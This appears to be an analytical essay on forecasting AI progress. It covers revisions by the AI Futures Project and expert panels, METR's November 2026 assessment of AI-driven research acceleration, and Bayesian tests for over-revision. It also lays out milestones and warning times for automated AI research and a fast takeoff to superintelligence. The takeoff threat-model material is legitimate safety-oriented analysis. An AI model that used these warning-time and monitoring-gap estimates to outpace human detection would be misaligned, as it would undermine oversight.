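The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The experts gave even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds by 2028. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which would reach eight hours in two more months at the present rate.

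These errors are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, at least for abilities that a computer can check, but not to move every date by the same amount. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction, and a run of mathematical results doesn't refute them. There hasn't been a takeoff, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting how fast one would be.

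Todd's allowance for company leaders also has limits, because it doesn't settle whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. If AGI could take up to three times as long as the two to three years Hassabis forecast, as happened with the six-month forecasts, it would arrive between late 2028 and 2035.

The panel has revised its views slowly. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

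### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts much more often, and has published its reasons each time. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI company that automates its own research in 2027. They later added a note to correct a common misunderstanding, explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published the scenario in April 2025, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

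The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. In August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 40% between the first two dates covers two and a half years, while the next 40% covers four decades. The most likely year is therefore earlier than the median, and a scenario set in that year will probably be too early even if the forecast is sound.

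The next three forecasts all gave medians for AC:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates came from the new AI Futures Model, which forecast coding automation several years later than the old model had. Lifland's personal view changed less. In 2025 Lifland distrusted the old model's December 2028 date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger system than AC, and chose 2030 instead. After a year and a half of revisions in both directions, Lifland's date was roughly the same as at the start.

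In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward mainly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement saves about 1.6 doublings, which at the new rate is six months of a total shift of nearly a year and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 thus contributed to both the faster trend and the lower requirement. This can be legitimate, but the lower requirement rested on his judgment of what coding requires, without a measurement that made it necessary.

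By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that AC would need an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but a starting uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest plausible figure, it would be the spring of 2030. In the full model, growth speeds up as automation spreads, so the dates are earlier.

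The August update shortened the timelines but made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now allowed for the training needed to apply a software improvement. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, went further and set a minimum of six months from AC to TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that the model might have missed. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead made their own takeoff forecasts faster than before or faster than the model's. Lifland did so because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

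### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected SAR to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest among them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change. By their calculation, the report implied a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with research uplift furthest behind.

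They then estimated a date for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
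| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier. But the staff reports behind the mid-2028 date may be too high, in which case that date should be later. The February date also becomes later if the runs must match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because runs that were already fast in May tend to show slower growth.

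The dates agree well, but most depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic's staff. If those were wrong, most of the dates would move together.

Lifland and colleagues also disclosed that the news differed sharply from their model's forecast. Even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration or more by November 2026. They considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

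Keeping only the runs that match the news assumes that the model was sound and that an unlikely run came true, but the model may have been wrong. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model, which gave an acceleration this large a 4% chance, and thought the chance was 30% if the model was wrong. Seeing such an acceleration should cut the forecaster's confidence in the model to about 35%, since 0.8 × 0.04 is 0.032, 0.2 × 0.3 is 0.06, and 0.032 is about 35% of their sum. After losing that much credibility, the model is a weak guide to the next 12 months, whichever way it errs. METR's own range also allows for a smaller acceleration than 1.7.

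The November forecast implies a view of takeoff speed. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks will have passed SAR, or come very close. So a forecaster who gives TED-AI a 65% chance before 2028 must give SAR at least the same chance, and must think that if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has at least a 65% chance of arriving by the end of that year. In those cases, the two would be months apart. METR's report did not measure the step from SAR to TED-AI or the step from TED-AI to superintelligence, so the forecast for both still comes from the model and the authors' judgment.

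### Too fast or too late

Tadepalli thinks people are revising too quickly. He doubts the step from SAR to TED-AI and METR's explanation for the acceleration, and he calls the revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". There is a case for this, because OpenAI published its researchers' much lower valuation of frontier AI less than two weeks after METR's report, and anyone who had revised a lot in response to METR should then have partly reversed that revision. But the criticism doesn't fit the AI Futures Project's whole record, since its December 2025 forecast moved later.

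Mowshowitz complains of nearly the opposite, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and that people should have made many of these revisions then. He asks what anyone had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

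Both complaints can be right. A forecaster who ignores small signals and then reacts to one dramatic report will revise too late and may also revise too far. The 4% figure supports Mowshowitz on the ignored signals, since a model that gave the companies' statements more weight would have predicted the outcome better. Tadepalli's case is stronger for superintelligence than for SAR.

### A test for excessive revision

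*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, sets out a way to test for overreaction before the outcome is known. The test starts from the fact that rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expected to give a higher probability tomorrow, they should already have raised it today.

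Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, which depends on the news. The average of q, written E[q], must equal p. The average squared change is therefore

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The average fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The right-hand sides are the same, so over any number of revisions, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). A rational forecaster whose probability changes a lot should, on average, also become much more certain.

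Suppose a forecaster's probability for the working proposition goes from 30% to 50%, then to 35%, then to 60%.

| Probability | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | | 0.2100 |
| 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| Whole series | 0.1250 in total | Rises by 0.0300 |

The squared changes add up to 0.125, so uncertainty should on average have fallen by 0.125. It has instead risen by 0.03, which looks like overreaction. When the question is settled, the total will rise to 0.285 if the forecast moves to 100%, or 0.485 if it moves to 0%. Both are above 0.21, the expected total for a rational forecaster who starts at 30%.

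One such series still proves very little, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose each piece of news was equally likely to be good or bad. The first would have moved the forecaster from 30% to either 50% or 10%, the second from 50% to either 35% or 65%, and the third from 35% to either 60% or 10%. At each step, the two possible new forecasts average to the previous one, so these are all rational revisions, and the forecaster had a one in eight chance of following this path. If the first piece of news had been bad, the squared change would have been the same 0.04, but uncertainty would have fallen by 0.12, and the forecaster would have looked too slow to react.

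Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to large collections of forecasts, where luck averages out. That is difficult with AI timelines because fifty forecasters who all respond to the same METR report don't provide fifty independent series, and critics tend to choose series that have swung.

The test also needs repeated probabilities for one fixed event. The AI Futures Project's updates have mostly featured median dates, and the main milestone changed from AC to SAR between August and November. The group also didn't state explicitly until August that it assumes no deliberate slowdown. Its supporting material had previously implied the opposite, though some of the forecasters had already been leaving slowdowns out. Anyone running the test across that change could mistake a new definition for a change in the forecasters' views.

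### What opinion adds to the evidence

Counting other people's reactions to METR's report as separate evidence can badly distort a forecast. If the report justifies doubling the odds on a proposition that starts at 30%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46%. If the forecaster then doubles the odds again for each of three well-known people who revised their forecasts after reading the same report, the probability reaches 87%.

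Opinions are informative when they reflect evidence that other people can't see. In April, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers who still expected automated research sooner than it did. It reasoned that if nobody inside the companies thought AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did had to count in favour. METR's staff are a stronger example, because they read the material that Anthropic redacted and have less to gain from a particular answer. Opinions can also be informative when they come from people who are good at weighing public evidence. People who expected fast progress have a better record of this than the superforecasters, at least on coding and mathematics.

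That justifies moving an estimate of SAR's date some way towards the earlier forecasts, and further if the forecaster has so far relied on the panel's medians. It justifies hardly any change to estimates of how fast progress will be after SAR, because company staff haven't seen that period either, and the people with the best records earned them on other questions.

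## Which observations by 2028, 2029 and 2031 should move a forecast

Nobody has seen AI research run without people, so forecasters can't check their views about it against experience. They can still decide in advance which observations would count for or against a short takeoff, and by how much. To do this, they need to estimate how probable each observation is if the working proposition is true and if it is false.

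### Likelihood ratios

Suppose a forecaster gives the working proposition a 25% chance. The forecaster thinks benchmark scores have a 60% chance of accelerating sharply in 2028 if the proposition is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

To revise the forecast, they multiply its odds by this ratio. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 3, or 50%. If scores don't accelerate, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, so the original odds halve to 1 to 6 and the forecast falls to about 14%.

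The two possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the current forecast of 25%. The chance of seeing the acceleration is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30%. A 30% chance of moving to 50% and a 70% chance of moving to 14.3% average 25%. Someone who planned to move to 50% after an acceleration but stay at 25% without one would average 32.5%, so their plan is biased upward.

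An event that both sides expect should barely change a forecast, however impressive it looks. For example, another record ECI score before the end of 2028 might have a 99% chance if the proposition is true and a 98% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.01, which would move a 25% forecast to 25.2%. Two years without a record would halve the odds, but neither side expects that.

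METR's record time horizon of 27 hours fell near the middle of the 15-to-40-hour range that Cotra gave about a 60% probability in January. Taken at face value, this result gave anyone who shared that forecast little reason to change it.

### Nine milestones

In the table below, "short takeoff" means that the working proposition is true. "Gradual progress" covers every outcome in which it is false, including those where SAR arrives after 2031 or superintelligence takes more than a year to follow SAR. The probabilities are illustrative, and forecasters should replace them with their own.

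| By the end of | Measure and source | Threshold | Chance under a short takeoff | Chance under gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Best ECI score and leading developers' training compute (Epoch AI) | Score rises 30 points in 2028 while compute grows no faster than in 2026 | 60% | 20% |
| 2028 | Long AI research projects (METR or another outside evaluator) | AI completes half of the projects that take a skilled person 1,000 hours, without help | 80% | 48% |
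| 2028 | Evaluations designed by AI (METR) | METR's staff judge half of them useful | 85% | 50% |
| 2029 | Research effort added by each ECI point (company data, checked by outsiders) | At least 15% | 60% | 30% |
| 2029 | Share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision (company data) and pace of progress (outside assessment) | AI does 90% of the work, but progress is no faster than in 2026 | 10% | 30% |
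| 2029 | Best ECI score (Epoch AI) | Average gain of 14 points a year or less in 2028 and 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2029 | Real work tasks (Epoch AI) | No public model meets Epoch AI's standard for an employee | 15% | 40% |
| 2031 | Company records (independent auditors) | A company reached SAR over a year ago, but top experts still beat the best AI in several fields | 2% | 30% |
| 2031 | World output (national statistics) | Growth of 6% or more in 2030, without a recovery from recession | 20% | 10% |

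A threshold is most useful when rival forecasts disagree about whether AI will reach it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink long timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects alone, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Those were reasonable triggers in early 2026, but meeting them would now be weak evidence about takeoff speed. Time horizons would reach three weeks of full-time work (120 hours) in mid-2027 at the current rate, and in early 2028 even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

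The second trigger may also be met soon. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That share would also pass 50% by 2028 in many scenarios without a short takeoff.

The 1,000-hour threshold, about six months of full-time work, separates the two trends. By the end of 2028, the older rate would give a time horizon of about 320 hours and the current rate about 3,300. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible could raise the older trend's figure to about 740 or lower the current trend's to about 1,400, but they would still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, which alone would not bring the older trend's 320 hours up to the threshold.

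No existing test is long enough. Timing four people on each of 50 1,000-hour tasks would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Evaluators would instead have to use real projects for which a company had already recorded its staff's hours.

The threshold is also a success rate, because a single success can be a fluke. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than in the main programme. One accepted paper doesn't show how often the system would succeed on other projects.

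Applied to a forecast of 25%, the illustrative probabilities give these revisions, taking each milestone on its own:

| Milestone | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ECI gains with steady growth in compute | 50% | 14% |
| 1,000-hour projects | 36% | 11% |
| Useful evaluations designed by AI | 36% | 9% |
| 15% more research effort per ECI point | 40% | 16% |
| 90% automation without faster progress | 10% | 30% |
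| Return to 14 ECI points a year | 8% | 33% |
| No model meets the standard for an employee | 11% | 32% |
| A year after SAR without superintelligence | 2% | 32% |
| World growth of 6% | 40% | 23% |

Missing some milestones would change the forecast more than reaching them. The newest models' evaluations are already borderline by METR's standards, so success by the end of 2028 would surprise few people and raise the forecast only to 36%. Continued failure until then would lower it to 9%.

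### How near SAR is, and how fast progress would be afterwards

The "gradual progress" column combines two different outcomes. In one, SAR arrives by the end of 2031 but superintelligence takes more than a year to follow. In the other, SAR doesn't arrive by then. Suppose the forecaster gives the first a 35% chance and the second 40%, which leaves 25% for a short takeoff. SAR then has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, and if it does, the chance of a short takeoff is 25/60, or about 42%.

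Completing 1,000-hour projects is mainly a sign that SAR is near. AI might have an 80% chance of reaching this milestone if SAR arrives by 2031, whether or not a short takeoff follows, and a 20% chance if SAR doesn't arrive by then. (The 48% in the first table is the weighted average of these chances across the two kinds of gradual history.) If AI reaches the milestone, the chance of SAR by 2031 rises from 60% to 86%. The working proposition rises only to 36%, because the chance of a short takeoff given SAR is still 42%, which would be the limit even if SAR were certain.

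Suppose faster ECI gains with steady growth in compute have a 60% chance in a short-takeoff history and a 20% chance in each of the other two. Seeing them would raise the chance of SAR to 73%, and the chance of a short takeoff given SAR from 42% to 68%. The overall chance of a short takeoff would rise from 25% to 50%, mostly because of the increase in its chance given SAR.

Theory supports keeping the two kinds of sign apart. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow, because new ideas may become too hard to find or some part of the self-improvement loop may become a bottleneck. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying progress at a stability boundary, where a small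 gain in research ability adds more to future research than the growing difficulty takes away, and not at any particular level of intelligence. The boundary's position also depends on how long a discovery takes to reach the systems doing the research, so a very capable AI could still fall short of it.

The milestone of 15% more research effort per ECI point is an attempt to locate this boundary. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depends on how fast software improves, so a forecaster who uses this milestone has to recalculate it whenever a better estimate of software progress appears. Crossing it would also indicate the loop's strength only at that moment, because Cunningham and colleagues expect that strength to change as bottlenecks appear.

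METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 gave a speed-up of about 1.8. Repeating it with later pairs of models could provide a check that doesn't depend on engineers' impressions. If pairs released about as far apart gave speed-ups of 2.5 and then 3.5 on comparable tasks, AI's contribution to research would be growing faster with each generation. Speed-ups that stayed near 1.8 would suggest regular improvement.

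AI's ability to design evaluations bears on both questions. Designing a good evaluation takes some of the research taste that SAR requires. It also has no checkable answer, and superintelligence requires AI to excel at many tasks of that kind. Newsroom America reports that the models METR tested in November also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI reached the 1,000-hour threshold while still failing at both evaluation design and scoring such arguments, a forecaster should expect SAR sooner but consider a quick passage from SAR to superintelligence less likely.

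### When a total accelerates but its parts don't

A group's growth rate can rise even if none of its members speeds up. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This rise may reflect Anthropic's increasing share of the total, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

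Suppose one of two companies has 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Similarly, the slope of the best ECI score steepens when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company is improving faster than before. A forecaster should check that individual companies' scores have accelerated too.

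A gain of 30 points in 2028 could also come from a new training method that raised the yearly gain once, as reasoning models seem to have done in Epoch AI's data. In that case, the gain in 2029 would again be about 30 points. On a quadratic curve, the yearly gain grows by the same amount each year, so a rise from 19 points in 2026 to 30 in 2028 would lead to about 36 in 2029. The 2028 result alone therefore wouldn't prove that the loop is strengthening, and one strong release could hide the difference of about six points in 2029.

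### Signs against a short takeoff

The most direct evidence against a strong loop would be a company that automated nearly all its research but progressed no faster. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company might need more automation just to maintain its present pace. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a study, first reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review it all.

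That result is only weak evidence about progress after SAR, when AI would also do the reviewing. The milestone therefore requires AI to do 90% of the research work with only high-level supervision. If progress still didn't accelerate at that level, the time people spend reviewing could explain much less of the missing acceleration, and a shortage of experiments or ideas would be a more likely cause. Some doubt would remain, since the last 10% could include the most important decisions.

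A return to 14 ECI points a year would be harder to interpret. If it came from the limit on reinforcement learning budgets that *METR Time Horizons* predicted, it would mainly change the forecast of when SAR arrives.

Companies might also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. If companies did so, the working proposition would become less likely, but the chance of a short takeoff if SAR were reached without such restraint should stay about the same.

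Predictions can also be partly wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75% in July. Their method averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% even in the original version, and progress on the median prediction was 84% of the predicted pace.

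At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would start later and take about 18 months instead of a year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. A forecaster who records only whether AI met each prediction on time would lose that information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose all four favourable milestones for 2028 and 2029 happen. Their likelihood ratios are 3, 1.67, 1.7 and 2, which multiply to about 17. Odds of 1 to 3 would become 17 to 3, and the forecast would rise from 25% to 85%.

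That multiplication is invalid because the milestones aren't independent within each kind of history. A training method that several companies adopted at once could raise ECI scores, lengthen the projects that AI can complete and improve the evaluations it designs, all without strengthening the loop. Three of the nine milestones use the ECI, so a fault in the index would distort all three.

The remedy is to take the observations in order and estimate the probability of each one given those already seen. Suppose faster ECI gains have already raised the forecast to 50%. Given those gains, 1,000-hour projects are more likely than before, even under gradual progress. They might now have a 90% chance under a short takeoff and a 75% chance under gradual progress. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2 instead of 1.67, so observing such projects raises the forecast to 55% instead of 63%.

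The reasons in a published list can be just as closely related. Three of the four reasons AI Futures Project gave for its April 2026 revision came from METR's time horizon series. A reader who treated all four as independent evidence would revise their own forecast much too far.

A single observation can also have rival explanations, and forecasters shouldn't give each one full credit. Davidson points out that the more someone doubts that AI labour caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, the more they should suspect that progress has become easier, unless hiring or extra experiments explain the acceleration. Either AI labour or easier progress would strengthen some part of the loop. But a forecaster who attributes the whole acceleration to AI labour can't also count it as evidence that progress has become easier.

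### When a date passes and nothing happens

Time passing without SAR is evidence too. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 20% in 2029–2031 and 40% later or never. The chance of SAR by the end of 2031 is then 60%. If 2029 begins without SAR, only the last two possibilities remain, and the chance of SAR by the end of 2031 drops to 20/60, or 33%.

Spreading the 40% evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the 20% evenly over the next three years, gives the whole path:

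| If SAR hasn't arrived by the start of | Chance of SAR by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% |
| 2028 | 50% |
| 2029 | 33% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 14% |

If the chance of a short takeoff given SAR stays at 42%, the probability of the working proposition would fall from 25% to 14% by the start of 2029. The actual probability should be a little lower than 14%, because a late SAR leaves less time for superintelligence to arrive before the deadline.

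The more probability a forecast puts on the early years, the further it falls if those years pass without SAR. Another forecaster might give SAR 10% by the end of 2028, 30% in 2029–2031 and 60% later. If SAR has not happened by the end of 2028, this forecaster's chance of SAR by the end of 2031 falls from 40% to 30/90, which is also 33%. The two forecasters' chances began 20 points apart, and two years without SAR would make them equal.

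Forecasters who keep saying that SAR is two years away have to explain what evidence offset the time that passed without it. To return from 33% to 60%, the first forecaster would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. For example, if AI were completing 1,000-hour projects and doing 90% of a company's research by then, the old 20% for 2029–2031 would be too low. But the forecaster should name the evidence and estimate its strength rather than simply move the date.

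Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revised a forecast after AI progress did not jump. There had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress was still faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The lack of a jump was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts at the time, even though progress later sped up further.

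Public silence is weaker evidence than a confirmed absence. Suppose that if a company reached SAR by the end of 2028, there would be a 25% chance that outsiders still didn't know. After public silence, 10 of the 40 percentage points for the period through 2028 would remain. Adding the 20 points for 2029–2031 gives 30 out of a remaining total of 70. The chance of SAR by the end of 2031 would therefore fall to 43%, compared with 33% after a confirmed absence. The 43% includes the chance that SAR had already happened.

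### How much warning each milestone would give

A milestone gives warning only if people learn of it early enough to act. METR's view that Anthropic's models of July 15, 2026 had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold became public 16 weeks later, on November 5. If going from SAR to superintelligence took nine months, a 16-week delay would use up about 40% of that time.

The 1,000-hour projects and the evaluations designed by AI would probably give the most warning, because AI could manage both before it reached SAR. If SAR came in 2030, either might precede it by a year or more. Delays in testing could shorten that warning, because outside tests usually cover public models, which can be months behind a company's best ones, and people need time to judge long projects.

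The ECI milestone needs a full year of scores, so its result would not be available until around January 2029. That could still give useful warning if SAR came in 2030. But a forecaster might put 40% on SAR arriving by the end of 2028 and 20% on the three years after that. Two thirds of their probability for SAR by the end of 2031 would then fall before the result is available. They should check partial results every quarter and accept that these are less reliable.

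Measuring how much research effort each ECI point adds could reveal a strong loop before people leave it, perhaps months before. But companies have mostly kept the necessary data private. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on the share of research contributions that AI produces and on the pace of software progress, because substantial automation could otherwise go unnoticed.

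People would take the three signs against a short takeoff as evidence that they probably have more time, so mistakes about these signs would be harmful. Growth in public scores could return to 14 points a year because a company had stopped releasing its best models. Public models could fail Epoch AI's tasks while a private one passed them. Reports of 90% automation without faster progress would be more reassuring if the outside assessors had seen the unreleased models.

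The two milestones for 2031 would give almost no warning of a short takeoff and would be more useful for working out afterwards what had happened. An audit that found no superintelligence a year after SAR would come too late to warn about that year, though it might still come before a slower takeoff finished. Growth figures for 2030 would appear in 2031, possibly after superintelligence existed.

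Frequent checks can recover some of the lost time. If evaluators checked once a year, a nine-month passage from SAR to superintelligence would have a one-in-four chance of starting and finishing between checks. Quarterly checks would catch it within three months of its start. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

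The best evidence about the speed of AI progress after SAR would come from the first months after it, leaving little time to use that evidence. If the passage from SAR to superintelligence took nine months, three months of measurement followed by another 16-week delay would leave just over two months. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and be ready to activate them as the evidence comes in.

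## How to write a public commitment to revise a forecast

A forecaster who decides privately how far an observation should move a forecast can later find reasons not to move it. A public revision rule makes this harder because other people can check whether the forecaster follows it. Two attempts from 2025 show how much such a rule has to specify.

### A checkpoint in 2028

In the June 2025 LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a writer known as Val asks people worried about AI to pause and reconsider if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today". Val compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors set the order in advance because they can easily find reasons to wait once they are losing money.

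Val's reasons are mostly psychological. Earlier generations expected disaster from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug or the end of the Mayan calendar. Val accepts that AI poses a real danger but suspects that some of the alarm comes from older personal distress, which makes things seem to keep getting worse whatever happens. Val compares this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. Val also thinks people have spent two decades trying to frighten others into acting on AI risk, with unclear results. Alarm makes sense in a short emergency, but it exhausts people when the danger unfolds over decades.

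Commenters objected mainly to the 2028 checkpoint date. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, so a 2028 checkpoint made no sense according to about 80% of registered predictions. The 80% was a rough impression, but the reasoning is sound. If a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and 2028 begins without AGI, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 falls only to 45/85, or 53%.

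Val replied that the question was about distress, not dates. Val had asked what people should expect to see if their focus on doom came more from emotional distress than from an accurate view of the situation. Forecasts that keep turning out too early might be one sign, but Val considered that a slow and noisy test. Another commenter pointed out that people would also learn little from a quiet 2028 about how dangerous superintelligence would be once it arrived.

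The objection about dates is weaker now that Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027, because that forecast can be checked at the start of 2028. The vague wording has become a bigger problem, and Val named nobody to settle disagreements over it. The longest time horizon has grown about twelvefold since August 2025, so people who follow AI's abilities could say that the world already feels different, even if those who follow economic growth could say that it feels the same.

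### A deadline for Anthropic's prediction

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt published in November 2025, tests a forecast that someone else had made. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such an AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt translated this into three abilities:

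- AI could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do virtually all the remote research work at any one company or laboratory.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. He expected that people at AI companies could judge the first fairly easily, but thought public evidence on the other two might come later.

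Anthropic's confidence was harder to establish. Its announcement used the words "we expect" and cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and put his own probability at 6%.

To get earlier tests, Greenblatt compressed the *AI 2027* scenario so that it reached powerful AI in March 2027. On that fast path, AI would usually complete two-week engineering tasks by June 2026 and tasks of many months by September. Greenblatt's own median expectation for the end of 2026 was AI that could typically do nearly day-long tasks and made research engineers about 1.75 times as productive. He then described how each side should respond to four possible outcomes:

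| Progress in 2026 | Greenblatt's forecast | Anthropic's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| On the fast path through June | Much earlier, with powerful AI by early 2027 rising from 6% to about 15% | Somewhat more confident |
| Faster than Greenblatt expected, but slower than the fast path | Earlier | Later |
| About what Greenblatt expected | Slightly later | Much later, with an admission of error |
| Slower than Greenblatt expected | Later | Later by even more |

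The same news can therefore move two forecasters in opposite directions, so a commitment has to state whose forecast it governs.

On task length, 2026 has come closest to the second outcome. Greenblatt halves METR's time horizons to estimate horizons on a company's own engineering tasks, which turns November's 27 hours into about 13. That is longer than a working day but far short of many months. Productivity can't be judged, because estimates range from about 1.3 times at OpenAI, compared with using an older model, to 12 times in Anthropic's Slack polls. Greenblatt had warned that this part might be hard to judge, and naming one survey in advance would have avoided the problem.

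### The parts of a revision rule

Val asks a community to reconsider its views without saying what its members currently believe or how much they should change their views. Greenblatt's analysis is much more precise, but an outsider's definition doesn't bind Anthropic.

| Part | Val's checkpoint | Greenblatt's test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proposition | None | AI with three listed abilities |
| Starting probability | None | 6% for Greenblatt, an assumed 50% for Anthropic |
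| Observation and its source | Whether 2028 "feels" like 2025 | AI's abilities, judged partly from METR's data |
| Date | January 2028 | July 2027, with checks during 2026 |
| Judge | None | None, though company staff should know |
| Size of the revision | "Pause and reconsider" | Numbers for one outcome, mostly directions for the rest |
| Place of publication | Public post | Public post |
| Cost of not complying | None | None |

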